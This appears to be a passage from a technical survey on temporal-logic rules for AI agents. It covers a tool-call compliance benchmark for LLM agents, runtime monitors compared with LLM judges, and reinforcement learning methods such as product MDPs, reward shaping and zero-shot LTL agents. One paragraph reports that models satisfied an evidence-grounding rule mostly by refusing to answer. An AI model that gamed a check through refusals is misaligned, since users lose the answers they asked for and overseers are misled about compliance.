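The benchmark has 12 kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, carried out with simple arithmetic tools. A program generates the rules for each task from a reference run. These rules specify which tools the agent must or must not call, how often, in what order and with which arguments. They are mostly safety rules and sequences of goals. Of the five patterns, progress and stability are missing, as one would expect when every run ends.

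Like Agent-C, AgentLTL can check each call before it happens, but it does so only for rules that a finite prefix can violate. It checks the other rules after the run ends. The researchers compared three settings. In the first column of scores below, agents ran freely. "Warn" blocks a call that breaks a rule, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. "Stop" ends the run after the agent breaks the same rule three times.

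| Model | Correct answers, running freely | Compliance, running freely | Warn | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
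| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models. Ending the run lowered compliance for three, since a stopped agent cannot make the calls it is still required to make. Stopping can do more damage outside a benchmark, where an agent may be halfway through a transaction.

Accuracy and compliance often diverged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 94 per cent of runs but had a much lower compliance score than Qwen3-Next-80B, which was right in 43 per cent. Most of the lost points were for calls in the wrong order. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models often batch calls that the procedure requires one at a time. This may be harmless in arithmetic, but not when one call is a safety check for the next.

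They also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13 to 57 per cent. The compliance score made up only half of the reward. The rest came from correct answers and similarity to the reference run, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the temporal rules.

One of their other rules can also be satisfied vacuously. It requires every name, file path or number in the agent's answer to appear in some tool's output, to catch answers the model made up or recalled from training. An agent that refuses to answer satisfies the rule because its reply contains none of these. When the researchers told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, Gemma-4-31B's share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6 to 13.1 per cent. Only 3.4 per cent were both correct and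 supported, and most of the rest of the increase came from refusals.

### Monitors compared with language-model judges

Companies often ask a second language model to judge whether an agent followed the rules. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with their monitor on records of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals in a text game and carried out simple science experiments. Their monitor uses a language model only to label each step with the propositions that hold, and does the temporal reasoning by progression. The judges received the rules in English and had to find all the violations themselves.

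The monitor that used a small model to label steps found violations more accurately than the largest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that their difficulty was in reasoning about time. The researchers used their own monitor's verdicts, based on perfect labels, as the correct answers. The comparison therefore depends on the formulas expressing the rules correctly, and it cannot reveal errors in translating the rules into formulas.

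A second experiment used artificial records to vary the difficulty. Models had to judge whether a record satisfied F(A ∧ XF B), which means "A happens, and B happens later". Smaller models began to make more mistakes when about ten steps separated A and B, and their accuracy was close to chance at longer distances. The strongest models stayed accurate on this formula at distances of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell on a more complex formula. None of the models could use outside tools, so a judge that can write and run its own checking program might do much better.

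The paper's leading example is the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. This is a plain response formula, so a monitor with three verdicts can never report a violation, even if an invoice has been unpaid for ten years. An auditor could treat the end of the financial year as the end of the trace and list the unpaid invoices. To catch a late payment while the system is running, the company has to add a deadline to the rule.

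## Training an agent to satisfy a formula

Like a monitor, an agent learning a task needs to track the run's progress on the formula. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy to increase its expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so early rewards count for more. Most learning methods assume that each reward depends only on the current state and action. Whether a run satisfies a temporal formula depends on the run's history, so a reward for satisfying the formula breaks this assumption.

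The usual solution adds the relevant history to the state:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
2. Run the automaton beside the environment. After each step, the labelling function reports which propositions are true, and the automaton moves to its next state.
3. Give the policy the pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the automaton.
4. Reward the agent when the automaton is in an accepting state.

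The pairs are the states of a new MDP, the product MDP. If an action takes the environment from s to s′ with some probability, it takes the pair (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the state that the automaton reaches from q when it reads L(s′). In the product, the reward depends only on the current pair, so ordinary learning methods work again.

### An automaton built by hand

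Suppose the inspection robot must visit a, later visit b, and never enter the hazard zone:

G ¬h ∧ F(a ∧ F b)

Four states are enough for the automaton. The table shows the transitions from each state. No label contains more than one of a, b and h, because the robot is in one place at a time.

| State | Label with a | Label with b | Label with h | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: nothing done | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ | q₀ |
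| q₁: a visited | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | q₁ |
| q₂: both visited | q₂ | q₂ | q₃ | q₂ |
| q₃: violated | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ | q₃ |

A visit to b in state q₀ changes nothing, because the formula requires a visit to b after a. The only accepting state is q₂.

Let the plant be a grid of 100 cells, with one cell each for a, b, h and c. The formula doesn't mention the battery, so we can treat the robot's cell alone as the state of the environment. The product then has 100 × 4 = 400 pairs. Five of them can never occur: the robot cannot be at a in state q₀, at b in state q₁, or at h in any state except q₃.

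The number of pairs can grow quickly with the task. If the robot must visit n checkpoints in any order, the automaton has to track which ones it has visited, which takes 2ⁿ states. With ten checkpoints, there are 1,024 automaton states and 102,400 pairs. The software can store the current automaton state and update it after each step, so it doesn't need to list all the pairs in advance. But the agent still has to learn what to do in many more situations.

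Here is one run, with a reward of 1 for each step in q₂ and 0 otherwise.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ∅ | {b} | ∅ | {a} | ∅ | {b} | ∅ |
| Automaton state | q₀ | q₀ | q₀ | q₁ | q₁ | q₂ | q₂ |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robot may be in the same corridor cell at steps 2 and 4, but the automaton state lets the policy send it towards a at step 2 and towards b at step 4.

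If the robot stays out of the hazard zone after step 6, it collects a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9), or about 5.9. If it enters the zone at step 7, the automaton moves to q₃ and the rewards stop, but the robot keeps the 1.1 it has already earned. The return therefore differs from the satisfaction probability, and maximising one does not necessarily maximise the other.

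### Acceptance on infinite runs

An infinite run has no last state, so a Büchi automaton accepts a run if accepting states occur infinitely often. In the example, the automaton can leave q₂ only for q₃, from which it never returns. So q₂ occurs infinitely often exactly when the robot completes both visits in order and never enters the hazard zone.

Each of the five patterns has a small Büchi automaton.

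| Pattern | States | Accepting state |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, G ¬h | No violation so far; violated | No violation so far |
| Goal, F a | Not yet visited; visited | Visited |
| Progress, GF a | At a now; not at a now | At a now |
| Response, G(low → F c) | No warning waiting; a warning waiting | No warning waiting |
| Stability, FG c | Not committed; committed; failed | Committed |

The first four automata are deterministic. The automaton for GF a only needs to track whether the robot is currently at a. It enters its accepting state infinitely often exactly when the robot is at a infinitely often.

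The same idea fails for stability, FG c. An automaton that records whether the robot is at the charger, and is in an accepting state when the robot is there, recognises GF c. If we change it so that any step away from the charger puts it in a rejecting state permanently, it recognises G c. No other deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG c either, which can be proved by contradiction.

1. Give it a trace on which c holds at every step. FG c is true, so the automaton must reach an accepting state after some finite number of steps.
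2. At that point, insert one step without c, and then let c hold for ever. FG c is still true, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again.
3. Insert another step without c there, and repeat the process for ever.

The automaton visits accepting states infinitely often on the resulting trace, so it accepts the trace. But c also fails infinitely often, so FG c is false. The argument relies on the automaton being deterministic, because each prefix then determines the automaton's state, and later insertions can't undo an earlier visit to an accepting state.

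A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton solves the problem by guessing. For FG c, it starts in the state "not committed" and can stay there whatever labels it reads. At any time, it may guess that c will hold from then on and jump to "committed" without reading a label. After the jump it is deterministic. It stays in "committed" while c holds and moves permanently to "failed" the first time c is false. The automaton accepts a trace if some choice of when to jump leads to an accepting run.

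On the trace ∅ {c} ∅ ({c})ω, a jump just before position 1 is too early, because the robot leaves the charger at position 2. A jump just before position 3 or later succeeds. If c is false infinitely often, every jump leads to "failed".

During training, the policy chooses when to jump. As Giuri and colleagues explain, the standard method adds the jump to the agent's list of actions. Choosing it changes the automaton's state without moving the robot. An agent can then learn to jump once it is at the charger and able to stay. Jumping late still satisfies the formula, but each step of delay postpones the rewards, so discounting encourages the agent to jump early.

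### Formula progression and shared subtasks

An agent can also track its task by progression, which means rewriting the formula after each step, as some monitors do. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) brought this method to agents with several tasks in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*. Progression works because a trace satisfies a formula at one position exactly when it satisfies the rewritten formula at the next.

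For the hand-built example, progression produces the automaton's four states. The formula at the start is G ¬h ∧ F(a ∧ F b). After a visit to a, F(a ∧ F b) becomes F b ∨ F(a ∧ F b). This simplifies to F b, because a run that still has an a followed by a b also has a b. The whole formula is then G ¬h ∧ F b, which corresponds to q₁. After a visit to b, only G ¬h remains. A visit to h makes the formula "false".

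Different tasks can have the same remainder, which reduces what the agent has to learn. Suppose a robot has one task to visit a and then charge, F(a ∧ F c), and another to visit b and then charge, F(b ∧ F c). After the visit, the remainder of either task is F c, so the robot has to learn the way to the charger only once. With ten tasks of this form, it has 11 formulas to learn, compared with 20 if it learned every stage of every task separately.

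Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm, LPOPL, keeps a separate table of Q-values for each formula. A Q-value estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting as well as possible afterwards. In each episode the agent pursues one task and chooses actions using the table for the part that remains. The algorithm updates every table after each step, which is possible because Q-learning can learn about one policy while the agent follows another. If the robot happens to pass b while pursuing the task for a, the step also improves its estimates for the task that starts with b.

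The combined tables also avoid a weakness of methods that solve subtasks one by one. In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, the agent has to collect wood and iron in either order and then use a factory. An agent that always takes the shortest route to its next item may end up far from the factory. LPOPL learns values for the whole remaining task, so it can take a longer route to the first item if that shortens the total route. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that LPOPL outperformed the best earlier method on randomly generated maps.

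The algorithm handles only co-safe formulas, also called guarantee formulas. This excludes G ¬h, but a designer can use ¬h U a instead. The separate tables are also a limitation, since an agent given a new formula may have no table for it. A later system, LTL2Action (2021), replaces the tables with one neural network that takes the remaining formula as input.

### Sparse rewards and shaping

An agent rewarded only for finishing a task gets no useful feedback until it finishes by chance. Suppose random exploration reaches a in one episode out of 100, and goes on to reach b in one out of 100 of those. The agent then needs about 10,000 episodes to get its first reward. If it were also rewarded for reaching a, it would get feedback after about 100. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping. It is easy to automate here because the automaton already records the stages of the task.

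But partial rewards can give an agent a higher return for leaving a task unfinished than for completing it. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng) gives a worked example. A robot has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. Each automaton state has a distance from acceptance, which depends on how many labels trigger each move along the way. Here the distance is 2 at the start, 1 after one flag and 0 after both. Each move earns a reward equal to the reduction in distance, so each flag is worth 1. With γ = 0.9, three possible runs earn the returns in the third column.

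| Run | Events | Progress reward | With a penalty for waiting | After one adaptive update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | Blue flag at step 10 | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 |
| Finished | Orange flag at step 16, blue at step 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 |
| Violated | Yellow flag at step 5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

The unfinished run has a higher return than the finished one because it collects its only flag early. Penalising the agent for every step without progress, an obvious remedy, makes the violation the best choice in the fourth column, because touching the yellow flag ends the episode and stops the penalties.

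Kwon and colleagues instead change the rewards during training. If the agent's success rate stays too low, their program adds a large number to the distance of every state at or before the point where the agent got stuck. With an increase of 100, the reward for the last flag becomes 101, while the reward for the first stays at 1. The finished run then earns 0.9¹⁵ + 101 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.85, far more than the other runs.

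They prove that after some finite number of updates, a policy with the highest return also gets as far in the task as any policy can. However, they measure a policy's progress by the best stage it has a nonzero probability of reaching. A policy that finishes one run in a thousand counts as finishing, so the theorem does not guarantee a high success rate. In tests in an office, a taxi world, a box of floating balls and a simulated running robot, their method generally learned sooner and completed more tasks than the alternatives.

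An older remedy, potential-based shaping, makes the agent pay back its partial rewards. The designer gives each automaton state a number Φ(q), and a move from q to q′ earns an extra γΦ(q′) − Φ(q). Over a run of T steps, the terms cancel in pairs and leave

γᵀ Φ(q_T) − Φ(q₀)

If Φ is 0 at the start and counts as 0 when the run ends, the extra rewards add up to zero on every run. In the flag example, with a reward of 1 for finishing, the finished run earns 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, and the other two earn nothing. The agent still gets feedback when it collects its first flag, but it can't gain by stopping there.

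The better remedy depends on what the designer wants the agent to do when the task is impossible. If a wall blocks the orange flag, potential-based shaping gives every run the same return, so the agent has no reason to collect the blue flag. Kwon and colleagues want the agent to do as much of the task as it can, and their tests include blocked offices and missing balls. Visiting a is probably still useful when the inspection robot can't reach b, but if a robot must open a valve and then close it, opening the valve without closing it may be worse than leaving it alone.

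### Training for a single formula

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi's *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* handles sparse rewards differently. Its algorithm, ACQL, takes the places the agent must reach next from the automaton and gives them to the policy as goals. It then uses hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the place the agent reached had been its goal. A robot that misses a and ends up in a corridor still learns how to reach that corridor.

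ACQL handles safety separately from reward. It learns to estimate both future reward and the lowest safety value in the rest of the run, which is negative if a violation will occur. It considers only actions whose safety estimate is above a limit, normally zero, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. The safety rule comes from the current automaton state, so it can change during the task, as ¬h U a requires.

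The researchers compared ACQL with two baselines in simulation on a moving point, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. The first baseline, the Logical Options Framework, learns a separate policy for each subgoal and penalises violations heavily. The second uses reward shaping with a reward machine, an automaton that also outputs rewards. Each trained agent ran for 16 test episodes of 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates averaged over the three robots, with five training runs for each.

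| Task | ACQL | Logical Options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, then another | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Two goals in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| A goal and a zone to avoid throughout | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| A zone to avoid until the first goal, then a second goal | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Two goals for ever and a zone to avoid | 74% | 0% | 0% |

On plain goals, the Logical Options Framework is about as good as ACQL, but its success rate drops sharply when the task includes a zone to avoid, even though it loses 1,000 points for each step of violation in training. The last row shows that the robots can complete one loop, but it is little evidence that they would keep going, because an episode counted as a success if the robot completed a single loop without a violation.

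Two further experiments show that ACQL relies on both hindsight replay and its estimate of the worst future moment. Without hindsight replay, the agent learned only from the sparse reward, and its success rate over the first four tasks fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent. When the researchers replaced the estimate with the more common sum of future costs, success on tasks with safety constraints fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent. They also trained a policy for a robot arm to reach three places in order inside a storage cabinet while avoiding two obstacles. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and then worked on a real arm.

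ACQL requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it can handle tasks in the recurrence class but not pure stability tasks. Manganaris and colleagues plan to extend it to more general automata.

In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) avoid translating the specification into an automaton. They train a neural network, the predictor, that takes the run so far as input and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the specification. The policy receives the environment state and the predictor's internal features, which replace the automaton state. They reason that runs at different stages of a task usually have different chances of success, so a network that predicts success well has to distinguish the stages.

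The experiments support this. A simple linear classifier recovered the true automaton state from the predictor's features in more than 99 per cent of cases on two tasks for a four-legged robot. On one of them, which combines progress, response and safety, Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that had access to the automaton. However, it was the slowest to learn because it had no shaping.

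Actor-Predictor can also learn tasks that no finite automaton can represent. In a grid world, the agent had to complete one errand n times and then another exactly n times, and a larger n earned a higher reward. This is the same kind of counting as bringing one parcel for every request. Four of five training runs reached n = 9, and the fifth got stuck at n = 1. A competing method, whose automaton needed 137 states to count only up to 15, earned an average reward of 2.

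### Formulas the agent has never seen

All these agents learn a task by practising it, whereas a zero-shot agent has to satisfy a new formula without further training. Most recent systems do this by breaking the automaton into short steps. In each automaton state, some labels lead towards acceptance and others make it impossible. In the robot's task, the agent should reach a in state q₀ and b in state q₁, avoiding h in both. If the agent has practised enough combinations of labels to reach and labels to avoid, it can follow a new formula's automaton.

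The systems differ in how much of the plan the policy receives. DeepLTL (2025) gives it a whole sequence of steps, each described by a set of labels. LTL-GNN, by Giuri and colleagues, describes each step by a short logical formula, such as "queen and not knight", which a neural network encodes. An agent that has learned to reach a and to reach b can then use what it has learned about "and" to reach a ∧ b.

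One comparison of LTL-GNN and DeepLTL used a chessboard where the agent is a white king among five black pieces. On tasks that can be finished, LTL-GNN succeeded in 74 to 99 per cent of cases and DeepLTL in 67 to 99 per cent. Scores were lowest on tasks where the king had to avoid all five pieces until it reached a square attacked by two particular ones. On endless tasks, the results depended on the pattern.

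| Tasks | Example | DeepLTL | LTL-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, some with safety | GF knight ∧ GF queen | 95.7% | 92.8% |
| Stability, simple condition | FG queen | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| Stability, combined condition | FG(queen ∧ pawn) | 35.7% | 76.7% |

Stability results differ greatly between training runs. DeepLTL's average of 40 per cent has a standard deviation of 49 points over five runs, which is what two complete successes and three complete failures would produce. LTL-GNN's results also vary, by 28 and 37 points on the two kinds of stability task. A designer who trains one agent for a stability task may therefore get a very good one or a useless one.

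In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) give the policy only the current step. Once the step is fixed, the robot needs to know only whether to reach or avoid a region, not the region's colour. Their system, GenZ-LTL, therefore merges the sensor readings into one map of places to reach and one of places to avoid. A robot that has learned to reach green and avoid blue can then do the same with any other pair of colours. Like ACQL, GenZ-LTL treats the places to avoid as a hard constraint, and it estimates the worst future violation separately.

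An agent that takes one step at a time may choose an easy first step that makes a later one impossible, for example by going through a door that locks behind it. GenZ-LTL has a partial remedy for steps that are impossible from the start. It gives up on a step after a time limit and tries an alternative. In one test, the robot could finish by reaching either magenta or a place that was both blue and green, but the blue and green regions didn't overlap. Other agents kept trying to reach a place that was both.

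The same team later built the benchmark SpecRLBench, which Guo and colleagues used to compare GenZ-LTL with DeepLTL, LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings. GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a promising sequence of steps, and RAD-embeddings condenses automata for finite traces into lists of numbers. The table shows success rates for a simulated robot among coloured zones. "Familiar" formulas are of the kind used in training, and "unseen" formulas are of other kinds.

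| System | Familiar | Unseen | Familiar rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 72% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 85% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 96% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to formulas whose automata or sequences of steps are unlike those in training. But the unseen formulas are also longer, and successful runs on them took about twice as many steps for every system. If an unseen task is like two familiar ones in a row, and the agent is equally likely to succeed at each, its success rate should be the squared rate in the last column. DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL match these rates almost exactly, so length alone could explain their losses. The other three systems lose more than that, especially LTL2Action.

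The benchmark also has tasks for two or more robots. When the agents were trained individually and a central program divided up the work, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80 per cent of tasks where each robot had its own goals, and in 69 per cent of tasks where the robots had to be in the same kind of place at the same time. DeepLTL's rates were 63 and 51 per cent.

### How the experiments cover the five patterns

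The methods support different patterns, and the researchers did not test all the ones that their methods support.

| Method | Safety | Goal | Progress | Response | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPOPL | Until a goal | Yes | No | Until a goal | No |
| Adaptive rewards | Until a goal | Yes | No | Until a goal | No |
| ACQL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but untested | No |
| Actor-Predictor | Yes | Yes, but untested | Yes | Yes | Untested |
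| LTL-GNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but untested | Yes |
| GenZ-LTL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Until a goal" means that a co-safe formula can impose the requirement until the agent completes its task. For example, the safety formula ¬h U a requires h to stay false until a becomes true.

Most agents do worst on safety over long runs. SpecRLBench's endless tasks all include zones to avoid, and the table shows how often each system entered one in the coloured-zone environment.

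| Pattern combined with safety | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 44% | 32% | 5% |
| Progress | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Stability | 23% | 17% | 4% |

An agent can have a low violation rate without doing its task. On stability tasks for the robot arm, GenZ-LTL had no violations, but its automaton was in an accepting state only about once per run on average, meaning that the arm hardly ever stayed where it should. The other two systems did little better. GenZ-LTL held its position well among the coloured zones, however. In Guo and colleagues' own test there, runs without a violation spent an average of about 8,100 of 10,000 steps in the target region.

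The results for response are less informative than they appear. For the coloured zones, SpecRLBench's example of a response task is

GF blue ∧ G(blue → F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta)

Because blue must recur forever, this is equivalent to GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta), the benchmark's example of a progress task. The equivalence would explain why each system's violation rates in the first two rows differ by at most two points.

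Brozovich and colleagues' task for the four-legged robot has a different weakness. It includes the response formula G(orange → F yellow), which the robot can satisfy by never entering the orange area.

In both examples, the robot sets off the trigger by moving to a particular place, but a battery warning or a customer's request can arrive at any time. A better test of response would turn `low` on at random times and measure what share of the warnings the robot answered before the episode ended, and how long it took.

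## Formula or reward: what each can express and what can be learned

Training methods turn formulas into rewards, so a designer could skip the formula and choose the rewards directly. Littman and colleagues argue that rewards are an unreliable way to describe a task, because the right rewards depend on the environment. Their first example is an agent that must reach a goal without entering a bad state on the way, written ¬b U g. For the inspection robot, the formula is ¬h U a.

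### A penalty that stops working

Suppose the robot has two routes to a. The short cut crosses the hazard zone at the first step and reaches a at the second. The ledge also takes two steps and normally avoids the zone, but with probability p the robot falls into the zone at the first step and stays there forever.

The robot earns 1 when it reaches a and loses r for every step in the hazard zone. The discount factor is 0.8, and the first step after the choice counts in full. The expected returns are:

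- Short cut: −r + 0.8
- Ledge: 0.8(1 − p) − pr(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

The ledge therefore has the higher return exactly when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p

| Chance of slipping, p | Penalty needed for the ledge to win |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | More than 0.053 |
| 0.10 | More than 0.16 |
| 0.15 | More than 0.48 |
| 0.19 | More than 3.04 |
| 0.20 or higher | No positive penalty works |

When p is 0.2 or higher, increasing the penalty makes the ledge look no better or even worse, because a robot that falls is penalised for ever, while one that takes the short cut is penalised once. At p = 0.3 the inequality holds only for r below −0.48, which means rewarding the robot for being in the hazard zone. In general the limit is p = 1 − γ, so a more patient agent has this problem at a lower p. With a discount factor of 0.99, no positive penalty works once the robot slips one time in a hundred.

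The formula ranks the routes correctly for every p below 1. The short cut always violates ¬h U a, so its satisfaction probability is 0, while the ledge satisfies the formula with probability 1 − p.

Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function creates the right incentive at p = 0.3, but this is true only if every bad state carries the same penalty. If the designer sets a penalty of 1 for the cell on the short cut and none for the cell below the ledge, the return is −0.2 for the short cut and 0.8(1 − p) for the ledge, so the ledge is better for every p below 1. But these rewards are based on a map of this plant and may be wrong in another.

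### What memory adds to a reward

A reward can also use memory. If the state includes one extra bit that records whether the robot has been in the hazard zone, the designer can apply the penalty only on the first visit. Littman and colleagues say their own formulas succeed because the formulas add the same bit to the environment.

Applying the penalty once is not quite enough, however, because the ledge then has the higher expected return only if r(1 − p) > 0.8p. A penalty of 1 is therefore too small once p reaches about 0.56. The designer also has to withhold the reward for reaching a if the bit shows an earlier visit to the zone. The short cut then earns at most zero, and the ledge has the higher expected return for every p below 1, even with no penalty. An automaton for ¬h U a produces exactly this reward.

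So the example is an argument against rewards that depend only on the current label, and memory answers it. A harder problem remains because discounting makes a late success worth less than an early one. Recall the gate that opens with some probability q at each step. The robot can wait for it and reach a with probability 1, or take a side door that leads to a at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps the robot. For F a, waiting is better. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the side door has a return of 0.9, and the gate has a return of

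q / (1 − γ(1 − q))

| Discount factor | Gate opens with q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

At γ = 0.9, the reward favours the gate only in the first column. Raising γ to 0.99 corrects the result in the second column but not in the third.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no choice of discounted reward can solve this. They give a small environment in which, for any discounted reward, there are transition probabilities for which some policy is optimal for the reward but not for reaching the goal. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history. With small changes, the proof also works for safety formulas. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can choose a suitable discount factor, but usually the probabilities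 are unknown, which is why the agent has to learn.

### Tasks that rewards on states cannot express

Many reinforcement learning researchers assume the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) test this for rewards that depend only on the current state, action and next state. They consider three ways to describe a task: as a set of acceptable policies, an order of preference over policies, or an order of preference over runs. For each, they prove that there are tasks no such reward can express.

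In one example, the robot comes to two junctions and must turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Suppose a reward makes both left-then-right and right-then-left optimal. Then both turns are optimal at each junction, because the best action in a state does not depend on earlier actions. Turning left twice is therefore also optimal, although the task forbids it.

Another is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever one the agent picks. LTL can express this as G north ∨ G south ∨ G east ∨ G west, if there are propositions for the agent's moves.

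Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found sets with no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tried. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a task in a given environment or shows that none exists. But even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This supports Littman and colleagues' claim that rewards do not transfer well between environments.

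*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the orderings each can impose on an agent's policies. LTL and discounted rewards can each express orderings that the other cannot.

- Only LTL can make a sudden jump. If a robot enters the hazard zone with probability ε at each step, G ¬h has satisfaction probability 1 for ε = 0 and 0 for any larger ε. The discounted return changes gradually as ε grows, even if the reward comes from an automaton with memory.
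- Only rewards can rank three certain outcomes. If the robot can reach the charger in exactly 5, 10 or 20 steps, a reward can prefer them in that order. A formula is either true or false of each run, so at least two of the three routes must tie.

These results require an objective to rank all policies correctly. A less expressive objective may be enough for a designer who only needs the best policy to be right. The comparison also excludes history-dependent policies, which temporal tasks often need.

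*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which rewards can express three further kinds of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example of a modal task is always being able to return to the charger, which LTL cannot express either.

### Why trials cannot settle "always"

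The second example from Littman and colleagues concerns learning. Suppose the robot is at the charger and must stay there (G c). At each step it can use one of two clamps. A clamp holds the robot in place for the next step with probability p. If the clamp slips, the robot rolls away and violates the formula.

The chance that the clamp holds for n steps is pⁿ. If p = 1, this is 1 for every n, so G c has satisfaction probability 1. If p is even slightly below 1, pⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, so the satisfaction probability is 0. When one clamp is perfect and the other is not, the robot has to find out which one is perfect.

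No number of successful trials can prove that a clamp never slips, though a single slip proves that it can. Suppose the robot has tried each clamp 10,000 times without a slip. A clamp that slips once in a million steps would produce this record with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99. More trials could expose that clamp, but for any number of trials, some clamp with a lower slip rate would almost certainly pass them all.

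With a discounted reward, a small error in the estimate does little harm. If the robot earns 1 for each step at the charger and γ is 0.99, a perfect clamp is worth 100 and the one-in-a-million clamp is worth 99.99. More generally, the simulation lemma shows that a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is nearly optimal in the real environment. LTL has no such lemma, because an arbitrarily small error in p can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

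### Which formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin answer the question for all LTL formulas in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They consider the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent must learn a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

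They prove that an agent can learn a formula with this guarantee if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. For example, a ∧ X a is finitary because two steps are enough.

The main step of the proof uses two plants that look the same. In each, a corridor has two doors, one leading to a and the other to a dead end the robot can never leave. The plants differ only in which door leads to a. Each attempt at a door succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays in the corridor.

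1. Until a door opens, the robot's observations are equally likely in both plants.
2. A policy's satisfaction probabilities for F a in the two plants add up to 1, because every choice of door that is right in one plant is wrong in the other. For ε below ½, no policy is within ε of the best in both.
3. So if no door has opened during training, the agent's chance of having learned a good policy is at most ½ in at least one of the plants.
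4. The chance that no door opens in N attempts is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. For the guarantee to hold in both plants, ½(1 − p)ᴺ must be at most δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 attempts if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No fixed number of attempts is enough for every p. The same argument applies to G ¬h if the dead end is a hazard zone, and Yang and colleagues show how to relabel a similar pair of environments for every other formula that is not finitary.

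None of the five patterns is finitary, so none of them has the guarantee. Each has a bounded version that does:

| Pattern | No guarantee | Bounded version with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬h | Stay out of the hazard zone for the first 1,000 steps |
| Goal | F a | Reach a within 1,000 steps |
| Progress | GF a | Visit a in each of the first ten blocks of 100 steps |
| Response | G(low → F c) | For each warning in the first 1,000 steps, charge within 50 steps |
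| Stability | FG c | Be at the charger at every step from 900 to 1,000 |

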